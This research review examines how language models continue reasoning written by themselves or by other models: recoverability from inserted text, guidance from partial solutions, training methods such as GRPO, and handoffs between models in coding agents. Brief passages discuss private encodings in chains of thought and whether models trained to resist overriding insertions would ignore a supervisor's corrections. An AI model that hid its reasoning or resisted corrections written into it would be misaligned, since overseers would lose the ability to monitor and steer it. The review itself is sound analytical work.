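Li and Goyal's data support the claim that benchmark scores don't predict recoverability, which is weaker than their conclusion that stronger models are often more fragile. AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark scores in mathematics and the second-worst recoverability, but across the models tested, the rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published rankings, is about −0.2 for mathematics and −0.4 for code. With 15 models for mathematics and 14 for code, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

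Models recovered least often from insertions at the very start of their reasoning. Average recoverability across all 15 models was 56 per cent there, 77 per cent after the first fifth of the model's own reasoning, and 81 per cent after the first four fifths. The large early gain is surprising because a chain of thought rarely makes much progress in its first fifth. Li and Goyal suggest that models usually begin by restating the question, and that this restatement keeps the later reasoning on track. When they kept the opening paragraph in place, average recoverability at the start rose to about 85 per cent.

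The explanation is plausible, but scores also changed at the later positions, where the prefix should already contain the opening paragraph. AM-Thinking-32B gained 34 points at the 60 per cent position, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 at the 80 per cent position. The two versions of the test must therefore have differed in some other way as well.

The inserted text is in the model's own style, so unfamiliar style can't explain these failures. Li and Goyal also repeated the test with distracting text from five other models. Mean recoverability was 74.4 per cent, almost the same as before, and no model's score changed by more than about eight points. With twice as much inserted text, R1-Qwen-1.5B's recoverability fell from 36 to 22 per cent over the same four positions, while Qwen3-1.7B's stayed at 72 per cent. The problems in this comparison were chosen separately for each model.

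Missing information can't explain these failures either. The model can see the question throughout, and at the later positions it can also see most of a correct solution. So a model can have everything it needs and still follow the most recent text. This matters for any experiment that treats a receiver's failure as a sign of hidden computation or private encodings, because a receiver with low recoverability may fail after a single irrelevant passage.

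The test shows less about whether a model can detect faulty reasoning, because a model would rarely have seen an abrupt change to another problem in training. Subtle mistakes in a relevant calculation are much more common. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) more directly tests how models respond to such mistakes. A model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution, Llama 3.1 405B changes a detail such as "1.5" to "15", and the first model continues.

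### The guidability test

To test guidability, Li and Goyal selected problems that the receiving model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They took chains of thought by three stronger models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, and put the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of each at the start of the receiving model's reasoning, so its own early mistakes couldn't interfere. The five best models solved too many problems for this test, which left ten receiving models.

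The shared problems in this test are ones that all ten receivers had failed or nearly failed. On these, no receiver averaged more than 9.2 per cent over the four prefix lengths. Scores were higher on the larger sets of problems that were hard for each receiver individually:

| Receiver | Shared problems, average | Own hard problems, 20% prefix | Answer already in the 20% prefix | Own hard problems, 80% prefix | Answer already in the 80% prefix |
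|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.0% | 14.6% | 7.7% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1% | 18.2% | 5.8% | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 8.7% | 20.8% | 5.4% | 49.7% | 34.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 9.2% | 14.2% | 3.8% | 31.2% | 22.6% |

Answer leakage inflates even these scores. Across the ten receivers, average guidability on their own hard problems was 26.7 per cent, and 18.6 per cent of the prefixes already contained the correct answer. The receivers could also sometimes succeed without help, because a problem solved once in eight attempts still counted as hard. The right baseline would be a fresh set of unaided attempts at the same problems.

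With the longest prefixes, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0 per cent of the problems even though 46.2 per cent of the prefixes contained the correct answer, so it must sometimes have rejected a correct answer. This is the only case in which Li and Goyal's finding that receivers often reject correct answers follows from the averages. The other receivers may also have rejected correct answers, but their averages don't show how often.

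In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted a complete correct solution after each successive thought in a model's attempt at an AIME 2024 problem, introduced by "Alternatively," as if the model had thought of it. Models often kept reasoning for thousands of tokens and doubted or dropped the solution. In one case, the model accepted the right answer only about 3,000 tokens later, and gave lack of time as a reason. The study is small and gives no overall rejection rate, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

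Checking an inserted solution is not itself a fault, because the model's input doesn't indicate that the experimenter chose a correct one. But a weak receiver may check badly, treating a correct argument as a mistake because it can't follow a difficult step.

Unfamiliar style doesn't seem to be the main cause of low guidability. Qwen3-1.7B learned partly from Qwen3-235B's output, yet it solved 25.6 per cent of its hard problems with that model's prefixes and 33.4 per cent with DeepSeek-R1's. The two sets of problems differ, so the gap means little. On problems that receivers could already solve every time, they still solved 98 to 100 per cent after a stronger model's prefix. Li and Goyal take this as evidence that the receivers are limited by ability rather than by a mismatch between the models. The result shows that correct text from another model does no harm on easy problems, but a receiver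 could get the same score by ignoring the prefix.

Scores may also be low because the prefix is cut too early. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted a model's accuracy on five hard problems as the prefix grew. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a decisive idea, such as the right theorem, and then rose sharply. A prefix containing the first 20 per cent of the words may stop before that idea and so provide no help.

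Guidability was higher in coding, where it ranged from 20.9 to 47.3 per cent on shared problems. To test whether the receivers were adding any reasoning of their own, Li and Goyal also forced them to answer immediately after the prefix. DeepScaleR-1.5B solved 36.7 per cent of its hard problems this way and 37.3 per cent when it could continue reasoning. With 80 per cent prefixes, three of the seven receivers did as well or better when they had to answer immediately. Much of the guiding text evidently contained the solution or something close to it.

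One exception was OpenThinker3-1.5B with the shortest prefixes. It solved 29.4 per cent of problems when it could continue reasoning and 10.4 per cent when it had to answer immediately, so its own reasoning contributed a good deal. As with the ZebraLogic grids, a receiver can solve part of a coding problem while writing out the program, so forced answers are a less reliable measure of leakage in coding than in mathematics.

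### Why complete traces transfer so much better

The receivers in Cheng and colleagues' study came within a few points of the provider's accuracy after reading complete traces. Li and Goyal's guidability test included two of the same receivers, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Llama-8B, which solved 6.1 and 8.7 per cent of the shared problems. The choice of receivers therefore can't explain the difference between the two studies' results.

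Much of the difference comes from the choice of problems. Cheng and colleagues sampled from whole benchmarks, which included many problems the receivers could solve alone, and Li and Goyal removed those problems. Suppose a provider solves 80 problems out of 100, and a receiver working alone solves 45, all of them among those 80. Given a partial prefix, the receiver might solve 44 of those 45 and 10 of the other 35. Its accuracy on the whole set rises from 45 to 54 per cent, which looks like useful transfer, but its guidability is only 10 out of 35, or 29 per cent.

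The other difference is the amount of text. A complete trace normally ends with the answer, whereas Li and Goyal never showed more than 80 per cent of a trace. Their results rise steeply with length, from 20.8 to 49.7 per cent for R1-Llama-8B, so near-complete transfer at full length would not be surprising.

Cheng and colleagues found 494 cases in which a receiver succeeded only with help, before the answer appeared. A case needed just one success in up to ten prefixes, whereas guidability is an average over all the prefixes. A receiver that succeeded from one prefix in ten would count as one full case but have a guidability of 10 per cent.

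Partial reasoning can help a weaker model solve problems it could not solve on its own, but not reliably. So if a weak receiver fails on a hard problem after a correct prefix, that is poor evidence that the provider left something out.

### How teachers, reinforcement learning and data affect recovery

The 15 models differ in too many ways for their scores to show what causes fragility, so Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models and changed one thing at a time.

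The choice of teacher can affect a student model's recoverability. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were trained to imitate correct solutions by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students reached similar benchmark scores and similar guidability, but after 300 training steps those taught by AM-Thinking-32B had significantly lower recoverability (p ≤ 0.005). The same happened with a 7-billion-parameter student. The teachers' own recoverability was 33.4 per cent for AM-Thinking-32B, 79.7 per cent for QwQ-32B and 71.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, so the students resembled their teachers even though they were trained only on correct solutions. Something in the way a teacher writes its solutions must pass on the weakness. Perhaps AM-Thinking-32B seldom returns to the question or abandons a line of thought, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

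Next, they took the fragile students of AM-Thinking-32B and trained them further with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then makes text from attempts with positive scores more likely and text from the others less likely. If 4 attempts out of 16 are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, which closed the gap to the other teachers' students. Benchmark accuracy rose by only 5.4 to 7.6 points and guidability by 8.3 to 8.7.

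Results from the off-the-shelf models are consistent with this. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B are versions of R1-Qwen-1.5B with additional reinforcement learning. Their recoverability in mathematics was 82.4 and 88.0 per cent respectively, compared with 60.6 per cent for the original, while guidability on the shared problems hardly changed. But reinforcement learning does not guarantee high recoverability, since AM-Thinking-32B's training also included it.

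Training on uninterrupted reasoning by a single writer can't fully explain why models are fragile, because GRPO also trains on uninterrupted attempts, all written by the model itself, and it greatly improved recovery. Li and Goyal hypothesize that imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning exposes it to failed attempts and rewards attempts that recover. If so, low recoverability is largely a correctable habit and is weak evidence of how well a model reasons without interruption.

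The last experiment tested how training data affects recoverability. LIMO-32B had learned to reason from just 817 carefully selected examples and had the worst recoverability of all. Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on small selected sets of 600 and about 800 examples and on larger, less selective sets of 8,000 and 8,800. The small sets didn't always produce fragile models, but recoverability varied widely between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores, which it didn't with the large sets. Choosing a checkpoint trained on a small set by benchmark score alone therefore wouldn't ensure that it was robust.

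### Training models to continue text they did not write

GRPO scores each attempt at a problem against the average, so when all attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Several methods from 2026 avoid this by using a misleading prefix to make an easy problem harder, or a helpful one to make an otherwise impossible problem solvable. Most of these methods exclude the prefix from the training objective so that the model learns only from its own continuation and doesn't learn to imitate the prefix.

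In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the opening portions of its own rare failed attempts. They ran R1-Qwen-1.5B 128 times on each of 7,500 problems and kept the 2,147 that it solved between 121 and 127 times. For each of these, they took one failed attempt and cut it where the model's chance of succeeding was closest to 50 per cent. Training from these prefixes raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 44.5 per cent, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it to 40.7 per cent.

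They then measured how the models responded to the first 30 per cent of a wrong or a correct solution, on 131 problems that each model solved some of the time:

| Model | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| After training on failed prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| After training on new problems of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |

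After training on failed prefixes, the model lost less from wrong reasoning but also gained less from correct reasoning. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, but how much it matters depends on the quality of the text a model receives. On these figures, the model would do better without this training if more than about 64 per cent of the prefixes came from correct solutions, so the training might harm a model that mostly works with reliable partners.

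Training on medium-difficulty problems (last row of the table) gave nearly the same benchmark accuracy, 44.0 per cent, so much of the accuracy gain may come from using problems of a suitable difficulty. But that model lost even more from wrong prefixes than the untrained model did, so better recovery evidently required practice at recovering.

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on prefixes from another model's failed solutions. The prefixes came from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and a controller lengthened or shortened each one to keep the learner's success rate near 75 per cent. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.2 per cent on five benchmarks after this training, compared with 39.6 after ordinary GRPO. It averaged 40.7 when the failed prefixes came from its own earlier version and 40.5 when the prefixes were random tokens. The model trained on Qwen2.5's failures also wrote about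 1.9 times as many tokens per response during training as the one trained with ordinary GRPO, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

At first, the learner had more trouble recovering from its own mistakes than from the weak model's. When Xu and colleagues held the share of the failed solution fixed, prefixes from the learner's earlier version lowered its accuracy by 14.9 points on average, compared with 6.9 for prefixes from the weak model. Late in training, the learner's own prefixes lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points and the weak model's by 3.9. Text from another model is therefore not always more disruptive than a model's own. A model may be especially likely to follow its own errors until it has been trained to reject them.

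*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) builds on Li and Goyal's test and has one model play two roles. The polluter rewrites about a tenth of a correct solution into a passage that looks coherent but misleads, and the agent continues from the altered text. The agent earns a reward for a correct final answer, and the polluter earns one when the agent fails, so the corruptions become harder to resist as the agent improves.

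At first the agent almost never recovers, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reward. Li and colleagues therefore show the model the original passage and the corrupted one together and ask it to write a short repair. They then train it to produce this repair when it sees only the corrupted passage. Repairs by GPT-5 were less suitable because the model considered them less probable. According to their approximation, the immediate benefit of training on a repair w is proportional to

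π(w) × ‖∇ log π(w)‖²,

where π(w) is the probability the model gives to the repair and the second factor measures how strongly the repair would change the model's weights. If the second factor were equal, a repair with a probability of 0.01 would help 100 times as much as one with a probability of 0.0001. In practice, improbable text usually produces larger changes, so the real advantage is probably smaller. The method improved recovery in all four models they tried, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

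Setlur and colleagues studied guidance rather than recovery. They selected 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all of 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They then trained the model on the original problems and on versions that began with 40 to 80 per cent of a correct solution. Its accuracy on AIME 2025, without any prefix, rose from 38.2 to 61.3 per cent. Prefixes written by a Qwen model worked about as well as the Llama model's own, so the benefit didn't depend on the model having written the prefix itself.

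The model learned to do more than copy the prefixes. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used it in about 90 per cent of its continuations. During training it gradually dropped the theorem for another approach, which it had initially used less than 2 per cent of the time.

Xu and colleagues seem to contradict this result. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with correct prefixes from the weak model, it averaged 36.6 per cent, three points below ordinary GRPO. Their problems were probably too easy. A problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve is usually easy for a larger one, and a correct start makes it easier still, so nearly all attempts succeed and the model learns little from GRPO. By contrast, nearly all attempts at Setlur and colleagues' problems failed without a prefix.

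Supervised training has had mixed results. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial errors didn't teach models to correct their own, even when the artificial errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) instead trains on successful continuations of the model's own wrong prefixes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) mixes ordinary examples with ones that contain a single error in the first step.

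The balance between resisting and accepting inserted text also matters for safety. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes RECAP, a training method that starts some of a model's reasoning with a flawed argument and rewards the model for still reaching a safe and helpful reply. The trained models stayed safe even after repeated attempts to override their reasoning. But Li and Goyal hope that a human or another model could steer unsafe reasoning by writing into it. If such training has the same effect as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to resist harmful insertions may also pay less attention to a supervisor's corrections.

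## Writing one trajectory by turns

When several models contribute to a trajectory throughout, each must repeatedly build on the others' text. Some researchers assemble a chain of thought from sentences that different models propose, and some let two models take turns running a coding agent. Models that read the same assembled reasoning agree much more often, though some of that agreement is on wrong answers. Coding agents that alternate between two models have sometimes outperformed either model alone, but the models share files as well as text, so this is weaker evidence about whether either could follow the other's reasoning.

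### Assembling a chain of thought from several models' sentences

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, use two kinds of model, generators and an evaluator, in a loop:

1. The generators read the question and the text so far, and propose candidate sentences of up to 15 tokens.
2. The evaluator computes the perplexity of each candidate.
3. The program adds the candidate with the lowest perplexity to the text and discards the others.
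4. The loop repeats until a generator ends the reasoning or the text reaches a length limit.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a candidate of m tokens it is

exp(−(1/m) Σ log p(token)),

where p is the evaluator's probability for each token. If the evaluator gives the three tokens of one candidate probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.41. For 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 it is 2.31, so a single unexpected token can eliminate a candidate. The rule favours sentences that the evaluator might have written itself. It should therefore remove odd wording that only a generator could interpret, but it may also remove a correct step that the evaluator did not expect.

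Pal and colleagues put the finished text into the reasoning blocks of five models and had each model answer. The main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. To limit copying, another model, o4-mini, first deleted any sentence that directly stated the answer. For comparison, the five models also answered with an empty reasoning block, their own chain of thought, or one from a single other model.

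The main measure is consistency, the share of cases in which two models give the same answer to the same question. It was 25 per cent without shared reasoning and up to 66 per cent with it. On a second benchmark, where the model infers a rule from five examples, consistency was measured by how similar the answers were rather than by exact matches, and it rose only from 54 to 62 per cent.

The rise on MedCalc-Bench is large enough that different models reading the same text could agree more often than a single model agrees with itself when it reasons twice. When Pal and colleagues had each model reason once greedily and once with random sampling, its two answers matched on only 20 to about 50 per cent of questions.

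The accuracy figures for MedCalc-Bench show how much the quality of the text mattered:

| Text in the reasoning block | Nemotron-1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% | 29% |
| The model's own | 14% | 24% | 43% | 38% | 41% | 32% |
| Nemotron-1.5B's | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 34% | 23% |
| OpenThinker-7B's | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% | 24% |
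| GPT-OSS-20B's | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Assembled from QwQ and DAPO, with GPT-OSS as evaluator | 39% | 37% | 41% | 41% | 40% | 40% |

With the assembled text, the smallest model answered almost as many questions correctly as the largest ones. But a bad text could make a good model less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B got 45 per cent right with no reasoning and 24 per cent after reading Nemotron-1.5B's reasoning. Assembling a text from several models gave almost no improvement in accuracy over passing on GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning alone.

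Deleting the stated answers affected the weakest reader most. Nemotron-1.5B scored 39 per cent with GPT-OSS-20B's unedited text and 26 per cent with the answers deleted, so nearly half of its improvement over an empty block came from sentences that stated the answer. The other four readers' scores changed by at most five points, in either direction.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Pal and colleagues found that models often converged on the same wrong answer, even when that answer did not appear in the text. The published averages give a rough minimum for how often models agreed on a wrong answer. With a shared text, average accuracy was never much above 40 per cent, so two models could both have been right in at most about 40 per cent of cases. Where consistency reached 66 per cent, they must have agreed on a wrong answer in at least about a quarter of cases.

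The pencil problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the text reads "14 × 12 = 165 pencils. Take away the 45 sold. Now divide by 3." Readers that accept the first line will compute 120 ÷ 3 and answer 40 instead of 41. Consistency is perfect, although the reasoning is unsound and 40 appears nowhere in the text.

Consistency therefore measures how strongly a text influences its readers. It does not show that the text is faithful, because the provider may not have relied on what it wrote, even when the transfer succeeds. Faithfulness is hardly defined for an assembled text. Different models may have written neighbouring sentences and another model chose them, so there is no single computation that the text could describe. Some of the agreement may also come from shared tendencies, since four of the five models descend from the Qwen family.

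Reinforcement learning can raise consistency without making readers more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with GRPO and gave their chains of thought to the same five readers:

| Writer | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, before | 11% | 30% | 11% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, after | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 12% | 25% | 25% |
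| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 45% | 44% | 46% |

After training, readers given R1-Qwen-1.5B's text agreed on answers more often, but they were not correct more often. However, the starting consistency of 11 per cent is suspiciously low, because readers given no text were about as accurate and agreed 25 per cent of the time. To agree only 11 per cent of the time, readers would have had to be right about largely different questions. The gain for Llama-3.2-3B is easier to interpret because its readers also became much more accurate.

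In a small human study, 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare rated chains of thought from four sources for clarity, ease of following and their own confidence that they had understood. Their ratings correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, but four sources provide only weak evidence. The participants also didn't have to solve problems using the text, since many lacked the medical knowledge. The two lowest-rated sources were GPT-OSS-20B alone and a text it had helped to write. Pal and colleagues ran this model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the low ratings may only reflect a dislike of its terse style.

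### Alternating models in a coding agent

A coding agent calls a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, the agent runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model writes the next command. *Proposing and selecting* can also be done at each turn. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which one model proposes several actions and another selects one. It is simpler to change models between turns.

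In August 2025, the team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software faults, tried this with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. At every turn, the program picked one of the two models at random and sent it the whole conversation. The team's prompt, published in an earlier SWE-bench post (2025), instructs the model to explain its thinking before each command. Each model could therefore read the other's short explanations, commands and command output.

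The team published scores for a random sample of 50 tasks:

| Models | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 33 |
| GPT-5 alone | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 29 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 16 |
| GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 | 39 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 31 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 20 |

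Only the pairing of GPT-5 with Sonnet 4 solved more tasks than the better of its two models did alone. A lead of six tasks in 50 could easily be luck, especially for the best of five combinations, and the team warns that the sample is small. The result on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified is stronger evidence. The agent strictly alternated between the two models and solved 333 tasks (66.6 per cent), again more than with either model alone.

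The practical advantage has since disappeared on this benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a score of 97 per cent for Claude Opus 5 alone, with the same agent program. The experiment is still evidence that frequent splices need not do harm, since switching between two models from different companies at every turn caused no measurable loss.

### Complementary skills

A mixed agent can do better than any of its members alone simply because they are good at different things. Suppose a task needs two ideas, in either order. On any turn, one model has a 20 per cent chance of finding the first idea and a 2 per cent chance of finding the second, and the other model's chances are reversed. Over 20 turns, either model alone finds both ideas about 33 per cent of the time. If they alternate for ten turns each, they find both about 83 per cent of the time. Neither needs to understand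 how the other found its idea, as long as the result remains available.

The security company XBOW proposed this explanation for its own agents, which look for weaknesses in websites. In *Agents Built From Alloys*, Ziegler (2025) reports that the company picks a model at random for each turn and presents the conversation as if one model had written all of it. Of the pairs tried, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, and their success on individual tasks was the least correlated (0.46). Mixtures of Anthropic models only matched the average of their members.

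Ziegler also compared pairs of separate agents, counting a task as solved if either agent succeeded:

| Two separate agents | Tasks solved by at least one |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4 | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% |
| Two agents that each mix both models | 68.8% |

Two agents that each alternated between the models did much better than a pair with one agent per model. If each task merely suited one model or the other, the two pairs should have done about equally well, so the models apparently had to contribute to the same attempt. This may be because tasks need several insights or, more simply, because changing models gets an agent out of a dead end. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

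Another company, Engine Labs, reports a gain of more than 15 percentage points from alternating GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 on its customers' programming tasks. *Alloyed agents* (Spurrier, 2025) describes a sample of about 500 tasks, divided between the mixture and the two single models. A task counted as a success if the customer accepted the proposed change. The mixture's tasks were slightly harder by GPT-5's rough classification, but the company did not match tasks between the groups. Both companies sell the agents they tested and reported the results themselves.

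Gemini 2.5 Pro helped at XBOW but not in the SWE-bench team's trial, so alternating between models with different strengths evidently does not always help. Perhaps security testing benefits more from variety than software repair does, as Ziegler's account would suggest.

### Whether the next model continues the plan

A mixed conversation may read as a single line of thought even if each model largely ignores the other's plan. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tests how much the next action depends on which model writes it. It stops a coding agent partway through a task, rebuilds its files in a fresh environment, and continues from the same conversation twice, once with the original model and once with another.

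The two models were Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. After a switch 30 per cent of the way through, the next command differed from the original one in 74 per cent of cases when the larger model took over and in 77 per cent when the smaller one did. When the original model continued instead, the figures were 35 and 6 per cent. They weren't zero because even greedy decoding was not fully repeatable on this hardware. The measure compares exact commands, so it counts two ways of opening the same file as different. Later switches changed less, probably because more of the work was already finished.

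Because the models solved almost none of the tasks, this experiment can't establish whether such changes of plan help. It does suggest that an agent can alternate between models without either one carrying out the other's plan.

### What the files carry

When an agent changes models, the receiver gets the provider's changes to the files as well as the text. To separate the two, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same company, stopped the first partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and let the second finish. In one condition the receiver got the edited files and the complete conversation, and in another it got the edited files and the original task without the conversation.

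| Models, with the one that starts first | Cheaper model alone | Files only | Files and conversation | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 60.9% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then Luna | 63.6% | 75.4% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol | 58.7% | 79.7% | 67.5% | 83.7% |

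(Opus and Sol are the stronger models. The scores for single models vary because each comparison includes only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.)

When the stronger model started, the files alone accounted for 57 per cent of the cheaper Claude model's improvement and 68 per cent of the cheaper GPT model's. Without the files-only condition, all of the improvement would have appeared to come from the text. The conversation also helped, and the outgoing model's summary of it worked about as well as the original (66.8 and 79.8 per cent). What these receivers gained from the text evidently did not depend on its exact wording. The model that wrote the text could still have used the wording in a way the receivers did not, since nobody tested whether it could continue from the summary.

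When the cheaper model started the task, the stronger model scored lower with the conversation and files than with only the files, by 3 points for Claude and 12 for GPT. This is probably because it followed the weaker model's mistaken ideas, much as models in Li and Goyal's recoverability test followed irrelevant text. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took more steps over the whole task when it got only the files, which may explain part of the difference.

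*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted agents at 181 points in 75 tasks. At 61 of those points the code already passed the official tests, so the next agent only had to avoid breaking it. When a Qwen model continued the work of another copy of itself, it succeeded in 46.4 per cent of cases from the files alone and in 52.5 per cent with the full log. The log mostly saved effort, cutting the median number of actions and observations from 99 to 41. An agent can often recover the information in the log by inspecting the files and running the tests again.

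Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AgentBaton* of what one model may need from another. The task was to fit peaks to spectrometer data. When Qwen3.8-27B took over from GPT-5.6 Sol 30 per cent of the way through, it fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinate system and failed. When it took over at 45 per cent, it succeeded, because GPT-5.6 Sol had by then confirmed the conversion x = 10⁷ / x_raw and obtained results using it. Qwen could also consult a log of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses, commands and their output, so the case doesn't show whether the files alone would have been enough.

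Li and colleagues doubt that frequent switching is practical, because errors could accumulate and the stronger model would repeatedly have to recover from them. But they tested only single handovers between models of unequal ability. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 were nearly equal in ability, which may be why alternating them did no harm.

### Reasoning that drops out between turns

An agent's conversation often omits most of the model's chain of thought. AWS's *Extended thinking* notes that, for older Claude models, the service automatically ignores reasoning blocks from previous turns. Newer models can reuse them, but Anthropic ties each block to the instructions, tools and messages that came before it. It also restricts the transfer of reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Software that connects different providers has to work around such limits. TanStack's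 *Thinking & Reasoning* describes one such library, which for several providers returns reasoning blocks only to the model that wrote them and passes on another model's history as plain text.

Losing this reasoning can hurt performance even when the model stays the same. An agent's history can include the reasoning from each turn, or only the actions and tool outputs. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, found that keeping the reasoning consistently improved results, especially in web search and software engineering. MiniMax says that without the earlier reasoning, a model has to work out its constraints and partial conclusions again at every turn.

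A receiver that fails after such a splice might therefore have been able to follow the provider's reasoning if it had received any. Li and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this. When the provider was GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which expose their reasoning, Qwen usually did better with the full conversation in its context than with a log file to consult. When the provider was GPT-5.6 Sol, which hides its reasoning, neither method was clearly better. Li and colleagues suggest that the missing reasoning is part of the cause, but three providers are too few to confirm this.

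### Conversations without shared files

In an ordinary conversation there are no files to inherit, which removes one complication. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write all the replies except the last, and another write the last one. They tried every ordered pair of nine models. For provider A and receiver B, the effect of the switch is

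Δ(A→B) = score(A→B) − score(B→B),

so the comparison is with B continuing its own conversation.

The Multi-IF benchmark adds checkable requirements, such as a format or a length, over three turns, and the last reply must meet all of them. GPT-5-nano scored 13.1 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.6 points lower when GPT-5-nano had written them. Khraishi and colleagues attribute much of this to imitation, since the model taking over tends to keep the format of the earlier replies, whether or not that format meets the requirements.

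The other benchmark, CoQA, asks a series of questions about a passage that stays in view, and effects there were smaller, at most about 4.5 points. Receivers sometimes stayed consistent with a provider's earlier answers instead of checking the passage. Across both benchmarks, 34 of the 144 switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with about seven expected by chance.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower on CoQA after replies from each of the other eight models than after its own. It may have performed worse because the other models' answers were unlike its own. Its replies could instead have contained useful information that only DeepSeek could use, but they were short answers to questions about a visible passage, which left little room for hidden content. The eight comparisons also share one baseline, so if DeepSeek's score on its own text was high by chance, all eight would look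 like losses.

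## Controls that separate unfamiliar style from lost information

DeepSeek-V3.2's losses after other models' replies could come from unfamiliar style or from missing information that only DeepSeek could use. To distinguish between them, an experimenter first has to rule out faults in how the text reaches the receiving model. The most useful next step is to have both the writer and another model read the original text and a paraphrase. If the paraphrase lowers only the writer's performance, the original wording may have carried information that only the writer could use.

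### Tokens cut at the splice

A splice can cause an error before any reasoning takes place. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that ends in "Hello wor", which a small OLMo 2 model's tokenizer splits into "Hello" and " wor". The obvious continuation is "ld", but the model gives it a low probability because " world" was normally a single token in the training text, so " wor" was hardly ever followed by "ld".

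Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition, which ended after a complete word or punctuation mark but in the middle of a token. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 15 per cent of the Chinese cases and 5 per cent of the code cases. When the researchers moved the cut back to the previous token boundary, those figures rose to 94 and 88 per cent. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer splits text.

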